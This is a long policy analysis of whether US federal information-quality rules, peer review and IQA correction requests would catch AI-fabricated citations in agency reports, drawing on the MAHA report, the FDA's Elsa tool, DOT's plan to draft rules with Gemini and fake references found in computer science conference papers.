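Some agencies now use AI to help read comments. According to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of Bloomberg reporting, CDC uses generative AI to judge whether a comment supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposal. The Department of Transportation uses AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment. This saves time, but staff who read only a summary are less likely to notice a strange footnote.

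### AI as a drafter and a reviewer

The most ambitious drafting plan to become public is at the Department of Transportation, which regulates aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini should be able to produce a draft rule within 20 minutes. He wanted staff to go from an idea to a draft ready for OIRA in 30 days, which normally can take months or years. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. A staffer said the department had already used AI to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule.

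More than 100 employees had attended a demonstration the month before. Attendees recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work and describing most of the text in preambles as "word salad". A preamble is the part of a regulatory document where the agency explains its reasons and evidence, so a false citation would most likely appear there. Three people present said the presenter showed little concern about invented text, because staff would check the drafts. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product".

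Proofreaders can catch invented sources if they have time and know the subject. The department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to write rules with AI to having "a high school intern" write them. Bridget Dooling, who studies administrative law at Ohio State University, thought agencies should try AI tools, but with a lot of skepticism. Four senior technology officials told ProPublica they knew of no plan to write rules with AI at other agencies, and one suspected that the department's claim to be leading the way was mostly marketing.

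The best-known case of an agency's own AI tool inventing studies is Elsa, an assistant that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced in June 2025 to speed up scientific reviews and other work. Within weeks, three employees told CNN that it had made up studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. One said that anything staff did not have time to double-check was unreliable. Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's head of AI, acknowledged the problem and said Elsa was no different from many other language models, The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reported. Walsh also told the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society that the FDA had not connected any of its models to the internet, for security reasons, so Elsa could not look up a reference in an online index unless the FDA gave it a copy of the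 index.

These accounts show that Elsa invented studies, but not how often or whether any got past the staff. They also describe the first version. *Gold Standard Science at HHS* (HHS, 2026), an annual report, lists the launch of Elsa 4.0 to all FDA staff among the past year's achievements and describes a National Institutes of Health platform that can summarize scientific literature and draft research documents. It gives no error rates for either tool, so an outsider cannot tell whether the newer Elsa invents fewer studies.

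AI may also help reviewers. HHS reports that CDC's Office of Science is developing Preclearance AI Review Tools (PARTs) for "AI-Supported Scientific Quality Review". The name suggests that authors would use them in step 1, before a document enters eClearance. A tool at that stage could look up every reference, which the clearance policy does not require anyone to do. HHS does not say whether PARTs will do this, and it has published no results for them.

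### Do OMB's rules on AI reach a report or a regulation?

OMB's main rules on agencies' use of AI are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. It covers AI that agencies develop, use or buy, so it applies to the analyst's chatbot. But its strictest requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI. The law firm Akin's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* quotes the definition as AI whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before deploying it, as the consulting firm ML Strategies (2025) explains. They must also complete an impact assessment, and stop using the AI if they cannot reduce its risks enough.

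The air filter report would probably not qualify, because it only makes a recommendation, which officials could accept or reject, and the chatbot contributed a single footnote. The memo excludes the use of AI to carry out basic or applied research, so it would not apply at all if the analyst's search for studies counted as applied research.

A binding safety regulation that Gemini had mostly written is a harder case. The department could still argue that it based the decision on its officials' judgment and that Gemini had only put that judgment into words. This argument is reasonable if officials chose the policy and gathered the evidence first, but weak if Gemini also supplied the evidence. Even if the department accepted that the use was high-impact, it would have to test Gemini but would not have to check the footnotes of each regulation.

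Other OMB requirements come no closer to catching fabricated sources. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Memos on AI Acquisition, Innovation* reports that each agency had 270 days, until late December 2025, to write its own policy on generative AI. These policies could require staff to check references that a chatbot supplies. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) covers the language models that agencies buy, but a model that met every purchasing condition could still invent an article. Agencies also publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) requires them to report each high-impact use individually, but an analyst's occasional use of a chatbot is unlikely to get its own entry.

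M-25-21 does not replace more general federal policies, so an AI-drafted report is still subject to the OMB Guidelines and the agency's own review process.

### The EPA's unreleased assessments

A dispute with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) shows how little outsiders can learn about an agency's checks on AI. In March 2026, the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) and the Free Information Group requested records on the agency's use of AI, including the screening tools it had used for seven chemicals. According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), the EPA identified only two types of relevant record, its inventory of AI uses and its "Final Impact assessments for high-impact EPA AI tools". It withheld the assessments under a legal privilege that protects internal deliberations. It said it had no records in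 13 other categories, which covered its general rules for AI and how it uses the technology. The groups announced an appeal in September.

The privilege is meant to let officials give frank advice before a decision, so it fits poorly with documents that the EPA calls final. The EPA could respond that a final assessment is still advice about whether to deploy a tool. There may also be few assessments. The National Law Review found 82 items in the EPA's 2025 inventory, and the agency classified two of them as high-impact, one deployed and one planned. Many of the rest were routine, such as scheduling or comparing documents, and the article concluded that the agency's adoption of AI was more aspiration than reality.

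The assessments cover tools, so they would not reveal whether a particular EPA report had false references. But they are the main check that M-25-21 requires on high-impact AI, and if agencies can withhold them, the public has to trust that the checks were adequate. In June, PEER's *EPA Embrace of AI Yields More Questions Than Answers* (2026) made a similar complaint about the EPA's draft plan for the evidence it will use in decisions. The plan includes using AI in water pollution permitting but doesn't explain how the tools will work or what effects they will have.

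### Flexibility or a fixed minimum

OMB has defended flexible review since it wrote the Guidelines. Its 2023 guidance on the memo repeats that it never expected agencies to implement the Guidelines in the same way. Agencies publish everything from outbreak alerts to long risk assessments, and OMB wanted to avoid detailed rules that would treat them all alike. It also declined to require agencies to confirm influential results before publishing them, which it considered too strict. Much of a reviewer's work requires judgment, such as deciding whether the findings of a study of one state apply to the whole country, and a checklist does this less well than an expert with enough time.

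Critics argue that flexibility leaves no minimum that anyone outside the agency can verify. An agency can comply with the Guidelines by having any process at all, and a published report does not show whether anyone looked up its sources. Some of the evidence comes from OMB itself. Vought wrote that many agencies had copied OMB's definition of influential information and that only some had robust peer review, more than a decade after OMB had required it.

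The argument for flexibility is much weaker for checking that a source exists than for judging its quality. Whether an article exists does not depend on how the agency plans to use it, and checking takes no expertise. Reporters took five days to go through the MAHA report's citations, including contacting researchers. That is a short time in a year-long rulemaking, but it is a sixth of the 30 days that Zerzan wanted for a complete draft.

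A minimum check would not, however, catch studies that do not support the claims they are cited for, which were the main problem Marcus and colleagues found in the MAHA report. To catch those, a reviewer has to read the study and compare it with the claim, and the number of studies an agency can read that closely depends on what the report is for.

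## Would peer review notice a source that does not exist?

Peer reviewers sometimes notice a source that does not exist, but reviewers of government documents usually look for other things. The Peer Review Bulletin requires agencies to have specialists examine important scientific documents before publication, but it does not require the specialists to confirm that the cited works exist. Reviewers at leading computer science conferences have missed invented references in papers they approved. Agencies also decide which documents are important enough to need review, so a document can avoid it.

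### Which documents the Bulletin covers

The Bulletin's basic requirement covers influential scientific information. According to the text OMB published in the Federal Register, this includes only information whose effect the agency "reasonably can determine". The effect does not have to come through a regulation. OMB's example is a government description of a technology, which can affect whether the technology succeeds commercially.

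Stricter requirements apply to highly influential scientific assessments. A scientific assessment evaluates a body of knowledge, usually by combining many studies, datasets or models and using professional judgment to fill the gaps. It counts as highly influential if it passes the $500 million threshold, if it is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or if it has significant interagency interest. The air filter report would meet the financial test if it led 50,000 schools to spend more than $10,000 each per year on filters.

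The agency decides whether a document is influential. The agency or the head of OIRA can decide that an assessment is highly influential. Members of the public can comment on an agency's review plans, and the agency has to consider their comments. But the public cannot enforce the Bulletin in court, because OMB wrote that it creates no enforceable rights.

| | Influential scientific information | Highly influential scientific assessments |
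|---|---|---|
| Who decides the class | The agency | The agency or the head of OIRA |
| Who reviews | Specialists who did not help produce the draft, usually from outside the agency | The same, but the agency's own scientists may not serve |
| What reviewers receive | The draft, the agency's questions and the federal quality standards | Also background information on key studies and models |
| Role of the public | The agency may invite comments | The agency publishes the draft for comment during the review, if feasible and appropriate |
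| What the agency publishes | Its instructions, the reviewers' names and their report | Also the reviewers' credentials and a written response to their report |

### What reviewers check

The agency gives reviewers a written charge that sets out the purpose of the review and the questions they should answer. OMB recommends that the charge include specific technical questions and a request for a broad evaluation. Reviewers should check that uncertainties are clearly identified and distinguish scientific facts from professional judgments, but they leave policy decisions to the agency. According to the Bulletin, peer review typically covers the clarity of hypotheses, the research design, the quality of data collection, the methods, and whether the conclusions follow from the analysis, but OMB does not mention references.

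An agency could add reference checks to its reviewers' charge. If the health agency had asked its reviewers to confirm that each cited study exists and supports the claim attached to it, one of them would have searched for the Harmon and Ortega study and found nothing. But an agency that hasn't thought to check its own references is unlikely to ask outsiders to do it.

The rules for highly influential assessments make discovery more likely. To give reviewers background on the key studies, someone at the agency has to obtain them, which is impossible if a study does not exist. This would not catch an invented source in a minor footnote, but publishing the draft for comment might, because outsiders can look for errors while the agency can still fix them. Reporters exposed the invented studies in the MAHA report a week after its release, and they could have done the same with a draft.

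### Agendas, exemptions and waivers

Every agency must post an agenda of the influential scientific documents it is planning or preparing, and update it at least every six months. Each entry gives the document's title and purpose, a contact person, and the class the agency expects it to fall into. It also gives the timing of the review, its format (a panel meeting or individual letters), the approximate number of reviewers, and the expertise they need. Agencies must list a document even if they have waived or postponed its review. The public should therefore be able to see a decision to skip the review, but only if the agency has accepted that the document is influential.

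Some of the Bulletin's exemptions have little to do with fabricated evidence, such as those for routine statistics, financial information and sensitive national security matters. Others could cover documents that cite a lot of research:

- health or safety information that the agency considers time-sensitive;
- regulatory impact analyses, which estimate the costs and benefits of major regulations, although the Bulletin does cover the data and models behind them;
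- information that an agency issues with routine rules on grants, benefits, user fees or loans.

Officials from other agencies review regulatory impact analyses through a separate process. The public can also comment on most proposed regulations, but OMB does not accept this as a substitute for peer review, partly because the people who know a subject best may not send comments.

An agency head can also waive or postpone a review if there is a "compelling rationale". OMB expected waivers to be rare. It wrote that an agency with an unavoidable deadline should usually postpone the review instead of dropping it, and carry it out as soon as practicable after publication.

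Agencies send OIRA a summary of their peer reviews each December. OMB's *Information Quality Act of 2000* (2025) charts the number of completed reviews by year and by agency for fiscal years 2003 to 2023, although the Bulletin did not take effect until June 2005. The charts combine the two classes of document. Agencies must also report how often they waived or postponed reviews, how many panels met in public and how many reviewers were recommended by professional societies. They do not have to report what the reviewers found, so even complete figures could not show whether a reviewer had ever caught a false reference.

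### The MAHA report and the grant notices

The MAHA report fits the definition of a highly influential scientific assessment well. It drew on hundreds of sources to explain the causes of childhood disease, and the White House presented it as the evidence for new national policy. It was controversial, and the commission's members included the heads of several agencies, so it would qualify even without an estimate of its financial effect.

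The White House could argue that the Bulletin does not apply because a presidential commission is not an agency. But the Bulletin defines agencies as the IQA does, so it covers the Executive Office of the President, and the White House published the report as its own. The White House could also call the report opinion, which the Bulletin does not cover, but that would be hard to defend because the report presented its claims as research findings.

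The exemption for time-sensitive health information doesn't fit well either. OMB's example is the release of findings from a recent clinical trial that reviewers had examined before it began, which is very unlike a survey of existing research on chronic disease. The president's order gave the commission only 100 days, but OMB said that agencies accepting deadlines in legal settlements should negotiate enough time for peer review. The same reasoning applies to a deadline that the president chose himself.

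It is unclear whether anyone classified the MAHA report under the Bulletin, put it on an agenda or sent it to reviewers. HHS has a peer review page where an entry could have appeared. OMB's list of agencies' information quality pages, compiled in January 2025, four months before the report came out, includes no page for the White House or any other part of the Executive Office of the President. The head of OIRA could have designated the report highly influential without waiting for HHS. But OIRA is part of OMB, and OMB's director, Vought, was a member of the commission.

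The 2026 funding notices for teen pregnancy programs are a harder case, and it is unclear whether anyone classified or reviewed them. Agencies use funding notices to tell applicants what the government will pay for, and may cite research to explain why. A notice's effect on "important public policies" depends on how much money is involved and how much it changes the program. An agency could also claim the exemption for information issued with routine rules on grants. Critics could reply that a funding notice is not a rule, or that redirecting a whole program is not routine.

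If the exemption applies, an agency can cite a false study in a funding notice without outside review, and applicants may design their programs around it. The exemption does not carry over to later documents, so if the agency cites the same study in an influential report, that report needs peer review.

### False references in papers that passed review

The best evidence on whether expert reviewers notice false references comes from computer science conferences, which, like journals, publish papers after peer review. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, studied papers that the NeurIPS conference accepted in 2025. GPTZero had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers with software that flags references it cannot find, and its staff had checked each flagged reference. They identified 100 false references in 53 papers, about 1.1 percent of those scanned. Three to five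 experts had reviewed each paper.

Ansari sorted the references by hand and classified 66 as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Four others had working links or identifiers that led to unrelated papers. About nine in ten of the affected papers had only one or two false references, which are easy to overlook in a long bibliography. But one published reference listed its author as "Firstname Lastname" and its web address as "to be updated". Anyone who read that line would have seen the problem, so probably no reviewer read it.

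In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) checked the references in every paper from four high-performance computing (supercomputing) conferences in 2021 and 2025, before and after chatbots became widely available. Their software looked up each reference in six sources, including Crossref and Google Books, and they checked by hand any without an exact match. They ignored small errors such as typos.

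Bienz and colleagues called a reference "mysterious" if they could not find the work anywhere or if it reworded the title of a real paper. This report calls the reworded ones misattributed citations. They found no mysterious references in the 2021 papers. In 2025 they found 38, not all of them to nonexistent works, in 13 of 353 papers (3.7 percent). All four conferences were affected, with rates from under 2 percent of papers to nearly 6 percent. In one paper, more than half of the references were mysterious. They also found 46 references in 2025 for which most of the listed authors were wrong.

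AI is the most likely cause of the false references, because such errors appeared suddenly after 2021, but neither study shows that AI invented them, and Bienz and colleagues say they cannot prove it. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, and nobody disclosed using it for citations. Some authors may have copied a false reference from someone else. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an earlier preprint with the same mistake, and he suggests that a language model learned it from there. An agency employee could also copy a false reference from a published article without using a chatbot.

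The studies also cannot show how often reviewers catch false references, because they covered only accepted papers. The 100 false references that survived in NeurIPS papers could be what remained of 1,000, in which case review removed 90 percent, or they could be all that were submitted, in which case it removed none. Authors can also revise their papers after acceptance, so some false references may have been added after review.

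Bienz and colleagues report some evidence from earlier in the process at another 2026 conference, ICLR, where GPTZero found 50 submissions with at least one invented citation that reviewers had not flagged. Ansari reports that some of these papers had average ratings of 8 out of 10. Reviewers can therefore rate a paper highly without noticing its false references, but these findings don't show how many other submissions they did flag.

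Each study has narrower limits too. Ansari worked alone from references already identified by GPTZero, a company that sells detection tools, so he would have missed any that its software didn't flag. Bienz and colleagues chose conferences they knew and did not name them, to protect the authors, so others cannot repeat the study. Neither study checked whether real papers support the claims they are cited for.

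### Would an agency's reviewers do better?

Agency reviewers have some advantages over conference reviewers. NeurIPS relied on volunteers to review 21,575 submissions in 2025, whereas an agency recruits a few specialists for one document. The agency publishes the reviewers' names with their report, which gives them a reason to be thorough. OMB also considers its process for highly influential assessments stricter than some journal review, because journals often do not give reviewers the underlying data or models.

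Reviewers who know a report's subject may also notice an invented source. Invented references often name real researchers in the field, and an agency looking for expert reviewers might choose one of them. Farber knew immediately that he had not written the asthma study the MAHA report attributed to him. Other lung specialists might at least have wondered why they had never heard of a study with such striking results.

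Government reports are harder to check in other ways. Bienz and colleagues say that a conference paper often has 30 to more than 100 references. The MAHA report had 522 footnotes on subjects from food chemicals to psychiatric drugs. OMB lets agencies give different chapters of a large report to different reviewers, so only one or two people who know the subject may see a false reference. Agency reviewers, like conference reviewers, have to judge whether the argument is sound, and they tend to assume that the authors have read what they cite.

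An agency's reviewers would probably notice some invented studies, especially ones that support a surprising claim in their own specialty. They would be less likely to notice a plausible reference for a claim they already believe. The MAHA report's asthma reference might have stood out, but the report's invented study of adolescent anxiety supported a trend that real research had found.

### When reviewed information gets the benefit of the doubt

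Under the OMB Guidelines, a challenger has to rebut the presumption that peer-reviewed information is objective. This is reasonable for most scientific disputes, since it spares an agency from defending a carefully reviewed study every time somebody dislikes the results. In the Bulletin, OMB also hoped that good peer review would make courts and legislators less likely to second-guess agencies.

The presumption can protect a false reference, because an official who receives a complaint about the air filter finding might apply it to Harmon and Ortega on the grounds that the footnote names a journal. Legally the presumption should not apply, because the article does not exist and so was never reviewed, but the official would learn this only by looking for the article. The Bulletin relies less on journal review than the Guidelines do. It states that publication in a journal is not by itself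 enough reason to skip further review, because journals vary so much in how carefully they review.

The presumption can also come from a review of the agency's own report. If the air filter report passed external review with the footnote still in it, the agency could presume that the report was objective. How much this would hinder a challenger depends on the kind of fabrication:

- **Nonexistent citation.** The presumption makes little practical difference, because the challenger can easily show that the article does not exist.
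- **Misattributed citation.** The challenger can prove the error easily, but the agency can call it a typing mistake and say that the reviewed conclusion still stands.
- **Unsupported citation.** The agency can say that experts read the report and accepted its use of the study. The challenger then has to show that the experts were wrong or never looked at the study.
- **Invented data.** The agency can point to the reviewers' approval, and a challenger who cannot get the underlying data has no way to answer.

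Review therefore gives the most protection to errors that are already the hardest to prove. But the reviewers' published report could help a challenger. If the charge did not ask about references and no comment mentions them, the agency would find it hard to argue that the reviewers approved the citations.

### Does an old review cover a new calculation?

In a dispute over formaldehyde, a gas that manufacturers use in plastics, glues and wood products, the disagreement is about whether the EPA needs a new peer review after changing its calculation. This raises the related problem of how far the approval of one document extends to the next. Nobody has accused the EPA of inventing sources in this case.

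The EPA completed an evaluation of formaldehyde's risks in January 2025 under the Toxic Substances Control Act. In December it proposed to change how it calculates those risks. The calculation starts from an exposure level at which studies of volunteers found no irritation of the eyes or airways. Regulators divide this level by an uncertainty factor to allow for people who are more sensitive. The evaluation divided 0.5 parts per million by 3, which gives about 0.17. EPA's *Formaldehyde; Updated Draft Risk Calculation Memorandum* (2025) instead divides 0.3 by 1, which would almost double the level that the EPA treats as safe for short-term exposure. The EPA also proposed to treat the new level as protection against cancer, without calculating the cancer risk separately. It still says that formaldehyde poses an unreasonable risk to workers and consumers.

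EPA (2025) announced that "additional peer review is not necessary" because the draft follows the recommendations of earlier reviewers, and there is evidence that it does. EPA's Science Advisory Committee on Chemicals had criticized the cancer estimate in the earlier evaluation, suggested that preventing irritation could also prevent later effects such as cancer, and recommended an uncertainty factor of 1 or 3. The Human Studies Review Board, another advisory group, had said that no uncertainty factor was needed. The American Chemistry Council, an industry group, also said that the new approach reflected the reviewers' recommendations, according to Woodworking Network's *EPA releases updated draft risk calculation for Formaldehyde*.

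Opponents say the EPA chose the parts of those reviews it liked. The Attorneys General of New York, California and other states (2026) pointed out that the committee had also called the earlier method for estimating cancer risk appropriate and protective of health. They said the Human Studies Review Board had examined only a selection of studies on short-term exposure and had not assessed the EPA's conclusions about long-term risk. OEHHA (2026), the California office that assesses health hazards, noted that the committee had not reached a consensus on the uncertainty factor. In *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, an article for the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, Gehrke and Pacenza (2026) called it hypocritical to use old peer reviews to justify a new calculation while saying the calculation itself needs none.

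The attorneys general also argue that the EPA's own regulations require a revised evaluation to go through the same process as a new one, including peer review. The EPA says it has not yet revised anything and will decide whether to do so after considering public comments. Unlike the Bulletin, these regulations are binding, so a court could enforce them if the EPA adopts the change without peer review.

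The Bulletin would leave the decision largely to the EPA. It says that agencies do not need to repeat an adequate review, but should consider how new, complex and important the science is when judging adequacy. The EPA can point to earlier advice for each part of its calculation, but no panel has reviewed the combination of 0.3 parts per million, an uncertainty factor of 1 and no separate estimate of cancer risk. The case for a new review is stronger because this is a major change to an assessment of a very common chemical, and the earlier reviewers disagreed about important parts of it.

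An agency that relied on an earlier review in this way could also add references that no reviewer had seen. The White House replaced the MAHA report's invented sources within hours, and three of the new citations did not support the text. If specialists had reviewed the original version, the White House could have called the corrected one peer reviewed too.

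## Can the public force a correction after publication?

Members of the public can ask an agency to correct a false reference, and OMB expects the agency to answer. But nobody outside the executive branch can make the agency act, because courts have refused to enforce the IQA. The process is also slow. HHS aims to answer a request for correction in 60 days, and some recent requests have waited far longer. By contrast, the White House began replacing the invented studies in the MAHA report within hours after NOTUS exposed them, according to The BMJ.

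### How a request works

The Act does not define the "affected persons" who may ask for a correction, and agencies seem to read the phrase broadly. HHS has posted requests or replies involving a professor, a scientist writing on her own behalf and an advocacy group. A school official who relied on the air filter report would probably qualify, as would the real asthma researchers named on the invented article.

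The requester has to identify the information, explain why it falls short and supply evidence. OMB has suggested that agencies reject requests made "without justification", and if the information has been peer reviewed, the requester must also overcome the presumption that it is objective. This burden is hard to meet when the dispute is about how to interpret fifty studies, but easy when a cited paper doesn't exist, because the requester needs only the table of contents of the journal issue and, ideally, an email from the supposed author.

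A correction request can challenge facts and analysis but not the policy based on them. OMB's 2023 guidance also lets agencies send a brief letter to anyone who repeats points from their own earlier public comments. If a comment period has just closed, the agency may delay its answer until it has dealt with all the comments. So a reader who finds a false reference in a proposed regulation may get no separate reply until the agency has nearly finished the final version.

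The Act sets no deadline for a reply. Agencies set their own, and Vought wrote in 2019 that they frequently extended them without asking the requester and took a year or more to give a substantive answer. His memorandum made four changes:

- An agency may not take more than 120 days to respond unless the requester agrees.
- The reply must answer the requester's arguments about data quality point by point, and should not comment on either side's policy position.
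- The agency must share its draft replies, including replies to appeals, with OMB before sending them.
- The people who decide a request for reconsideration must not have worked on the first reply. They should be senior enough to disagree with colleagues who did.

The duty to reply point by point is the most useful of these against AI-fabricated evidence. An agency can defend its reading of a real study at length, but if someone asks where to find Harmon and Ortega (2019), it must either produce the article or concede that it cannot. The separate appeal reviewer helps less, because the first reviewer doesn't need to be independent to look up a title. OMB's role is also limited, because it checks whether a draft reply follows the memorandum's rules but does not undertake to check the disputed facts.

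An agency that accepts a correction request need only make the degree of correction it thinks appropriate, given the nature and timeliness of the information. But OMB's 2023 guidance says that corrected information must go through the same quality checks as new information. Under that rule, someone should have read the studies that replaced the invented ones in the MAHA report. Three of the replacements did not support the text.

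### How long HHS has taken

Professor Bar-Yam asked HHS in October and November 2024 to correct CDC's COVID-19 guidance. CDC replied on April 16, 2026, almost 18 months after the first request. It said that HHS had prepared responses at the time, but that "administrative transformations" in January 2025 had delayed them. CDC had since changed the web pages, so it considered the requests closed and invited him to file a new one about the current versions. It did not say whether his objections to the old versions were correct.

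Another requester, a Mr. Ivey, filed his request on November 23, 2025. In May 2026, 173 days later, CDC told him in an interim letter that it was still reviewing the request and expected to reply by July 15. That would be 234 days after he filed, nearly twice the 2019 limit.

HHS did promise the advocacy group White Coat Waste a response within the 120-day limit. The group filed a request concerning the National Institutes of Health on January 29, 2026, and HHS's interim letter of March 27 promised a response by May 29, the 120th day. Three cases are too few to establish how long HHS usually takes, and Bar-Yam's came during an unusually large reorganization. They do show that an agency that misses the limit sends a letter and faces no penalty.

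### Twenty years of requests

OMB must collect figures on how agencies handle correction requests, and in January 2025 OIRA published those for fiscal years 2003 to 2023. The government received only hundreds of requests over that period, fewer than 50 a year on average, according to OMB's *Information Quality Act Reporting Code and Analysis Repository*, which documents the data. Large regulatory agencies received a large share of them. HHS gave a November 2025 request the number 86, so it has received about four a year if its numbering began with the program.

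The National Archives' *Information Quality Correction Requests* page reports zero requests for every fiscal year from 2005 to 2025. This is unsurprising for an agency that mostly preserves other people's documents. But an agency may receive no requests because its information is sound, because nobody cares enough to challenge it, or because the people who noticed an error did not know about the procedure, and the Archives' page does not show which explanation applies.

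OIRA sorts final outcomes into corrections, partial corrections, refusals and requests that agencies redirected to another process. If an agency refused at first but agreed to a correction on appeal, OIRA counts only the later result. The categories have changed over time, and OIRA's data record every correction up to fiscal year 2006 as full, although some were probably partial. Where old reports said only that an agency had "denied" an appeal, OIRA usually assumed that the agency had corrected nothing. It estimates that this affects about ten requests.

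Data on who files correction requests, and what they challenge, go back only to fiscal year 2019. Several kinds of organizations and unaffiliated individuals filed requests, but no professional society did so between 2019 and 2023. That absence matters because scientific societies have members who could quickly spot an invented study in their field. The requests challenged material such as websites, printed brochures, risk assessments and the information behind regulations. OIRA classifies requests by type of document, not by type of error, so even complete figures would not show how many concerned a false reference.

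OMB cautions against drawing conclusions about trends from these data. The totals for 2003 and 2004 are too high because they include some routine requests unrelated to the IQA. OMB did not collect figures annually between 2019 and 2022. Instead, it asked agencies for five years of data at once in 2023, after the pandemic had strained the staff who handled requests, particularly at HHS. To spare agencies work, it asked for fewer details, so it could not fully audit their answers. It compared some answers with letters that agencies had posted online, but not systematically.

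The Federal Emergency Management Agency reported 24,433 revisions to flood insurance maps in the program's early years. OMB excluded them as ordinary corrections that the agency would have made without the IQA. Still, they show that very large numbers of people will ask the government to fix its information when an error costs them money, which a false reference in a health report rarely does to any one reader.

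In the law review article *Uncorrected*, Freilich and Price (2026) describe this as a general weakness in how the legal system handles information. They found that official mistakes in maps, patents, criminal records and information about medicines very often persist even when many people know about them. The causes they identify include weak support for public correction procedures and too much reliance on people acting in their own interest.

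### What the 2006 audit asked

The only major outside audit of the process is *Information Quality Act*, published in August 2006 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress. GAO examined how OMB was helping agencies, who was filing requests, and whether the IQA was hampering agencies' work, especially on regulations. It found that businesses, trade groups and similar organizations had filed more than half of the substantive requests. It could not determine what the Act had cost agencies, because neither they nor OMB kept track.

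GAO also found that, nearly four years after the deadline, the Department of Homeland Security and some other agencies had not issued the guidelines the Act required. It recommended that OMB set a deadline for the department, work with the other agencies and help the public find correction procedures on agency websites.

GAO now lists all three recommendations as implemented, but its evidence is thin. It relies on a December 2009 OMB memorandum on open government, which told agencies to publish more information online and to name a senior official responsible for the quality of their spending data. Neither instruction set a deadline for Homeland Security's correction procedure, though the department now has an information quality page. Agencies are still working on public access. HHS lists an August 2026 update to its information quality and correction pages among the year's achievements.

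### A request against the MAHA report

Suppose a children's asthma clinic had filed a correction request on May 29, 2025, the day NOTUS published its findings. The clinic objected to the MAHA report's claim that doctors overprescribe oral corticosteroids in 25 to 40 percent of mild cases, for which the report cited a nonexistent article credited to Harold Farber.

It is not obvious where the clinic should send the request. The law firm DLA Piper's *Make Our Children Healthy Again Assessment* (2025) attributes the report to the commission, whose members came from several agencies. The White House published it, but OMB lists no information quality page for the White House. Under the 2019 memorandum, each agency is responsible for the information it contributes to a joint report, and OMB's policy is that readers should be able to tell which agency is responsible. The MAHA report doesn't attribute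 the asthma passage to any agency.

HHS is the best agency to ask for a correction. Asthma treatment is within its remit, and it has a working procedure for such requests. ABC7's *RFK Jr.'s MAHA report contained nonexistent studies* reported that an HHS spokesman defended the report. House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2025) also wrote to Kennedy, the HHS secretary, in June to demand an explanation for the errors. A careful clinic would copy OMB on its request, in case HHS replied that the White House was responsible for the report. OMB would see the draft reply, and its director, Vought, was a member of the commission that produced the report.

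The clinic would challenge the information on objectivity grounds, saying that it is inaccurate and that the report fails to identify a genuine source for it. It could attach the results of a title search and Farber's statement that he did not write the article, neither of which HHS could easily dispute.

The clinic would have to choose its requested remedy carefully. If it asks only for the removal of the false footnote, HHS can delete the footnote and leave the percentages in place without a source. The clinic should ask HHS to withdraw the figures unless it can support them with a real study. OMB's 2023 guidance helps because it describes an errata sheet that explains both the error and how the correction affects the report's conclusions. For the asthma passage, a proper erratum would explain that the source did not exist, that the 25 to 40 percent figures had no known basis, and whether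 the commission still thought overprescription was a problem.

The White House fixed part of this without any request or explanation. According to PolitiFact, the passage no longer gives the figures and claims only that there is evidence of "overprescription" in mild cases. It now cites a real study instead of a nonexistent one, but Farber's study covers one Medicaid program in Texas and arguably doesn't support the claim. The clinic's request would then refer to text that is no longer online, and HHS could close it for the reason that CDC gave Bar-Yam. A request to correct the new sentence would be much harder to win, because HHS could say that a study of Texas is evidence of overprescription, even if it isn't evidence about the whole country.

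The clinic would also have needed HHS to reply within its 60-day goal to get an answer before the commission published its strategy on September 9, 2025.

| If HHS took as long as | The clinic would have its answer on |
|---|---|
| its own goal of 60 days | July 28, 2025 |
| the 2019 limit of 120 days | September 26, 2025 |
| CDC told Ivey to expect (234 days) | January 18, 2026 |
| CDC took to answer Bar-Yam's first letter (539 days) | November 19, 2026 |

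An appeal would add months to any of these dates.

### Has anyone filed one?

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that anyone has filed a request for correction over AI-fabricated citations in the MAHA report or any other federal document. Someone may still have filed one, since agencies post requests on their own websites, often long after receiving them, and the press seldom reports on them. Critics of the MAHA report went to reporters and Congress instead. When HHS published funding notices with false citations in 2026, the dispute went to court, as Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) recounts.

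The closest known correction request concerns real studies. In November 2025, CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism to say that studies had not ruled out a link. CDC justified the change by citing the Data Quality Act, another name for the IQA. According to Fierce Biotech's *CDC updates website to say vaccines may cause autism without new evidence*, CDC said it had failed to comply with the Act by promoting the statement "vaccines do not cause autism".

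Erica Larson, who has a doctorate in pharmacology and toxicology, asked CDC to take the page down and listed 24 objections (Larson, 2025). Some are matters of judgment, such as how much weight to give large Danish studies that found no association, but others are easy to check. For example, CDC said that about one in two surveyed parents of autistic children blamed vaccines, and Larson traced this figure to 42 of the 77 parents who answered one survey. She also pointed out that the page described studies without a full list of references.

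Larson demanded a reply to each point and was angry that the burden of proof fell on her. CDC had changed its position by declaring its old statement unproven, but she had to prove that its new statements were wrong. Under the Act, an agency can invoke the quality standards to rewrite its own page whenever it likes, while a member of the public who invokes them has to file a request, meet the burden of proof and wait.

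### What happens after a refusal

If an agency refuses a correction request, different officials should decide any request for reconsideration, though OMB allows the experts who wrote the original document to present their views to them. If those officials also refuse, the IQA provides no further remedy, and judges have declined to enforce it on several grounds.

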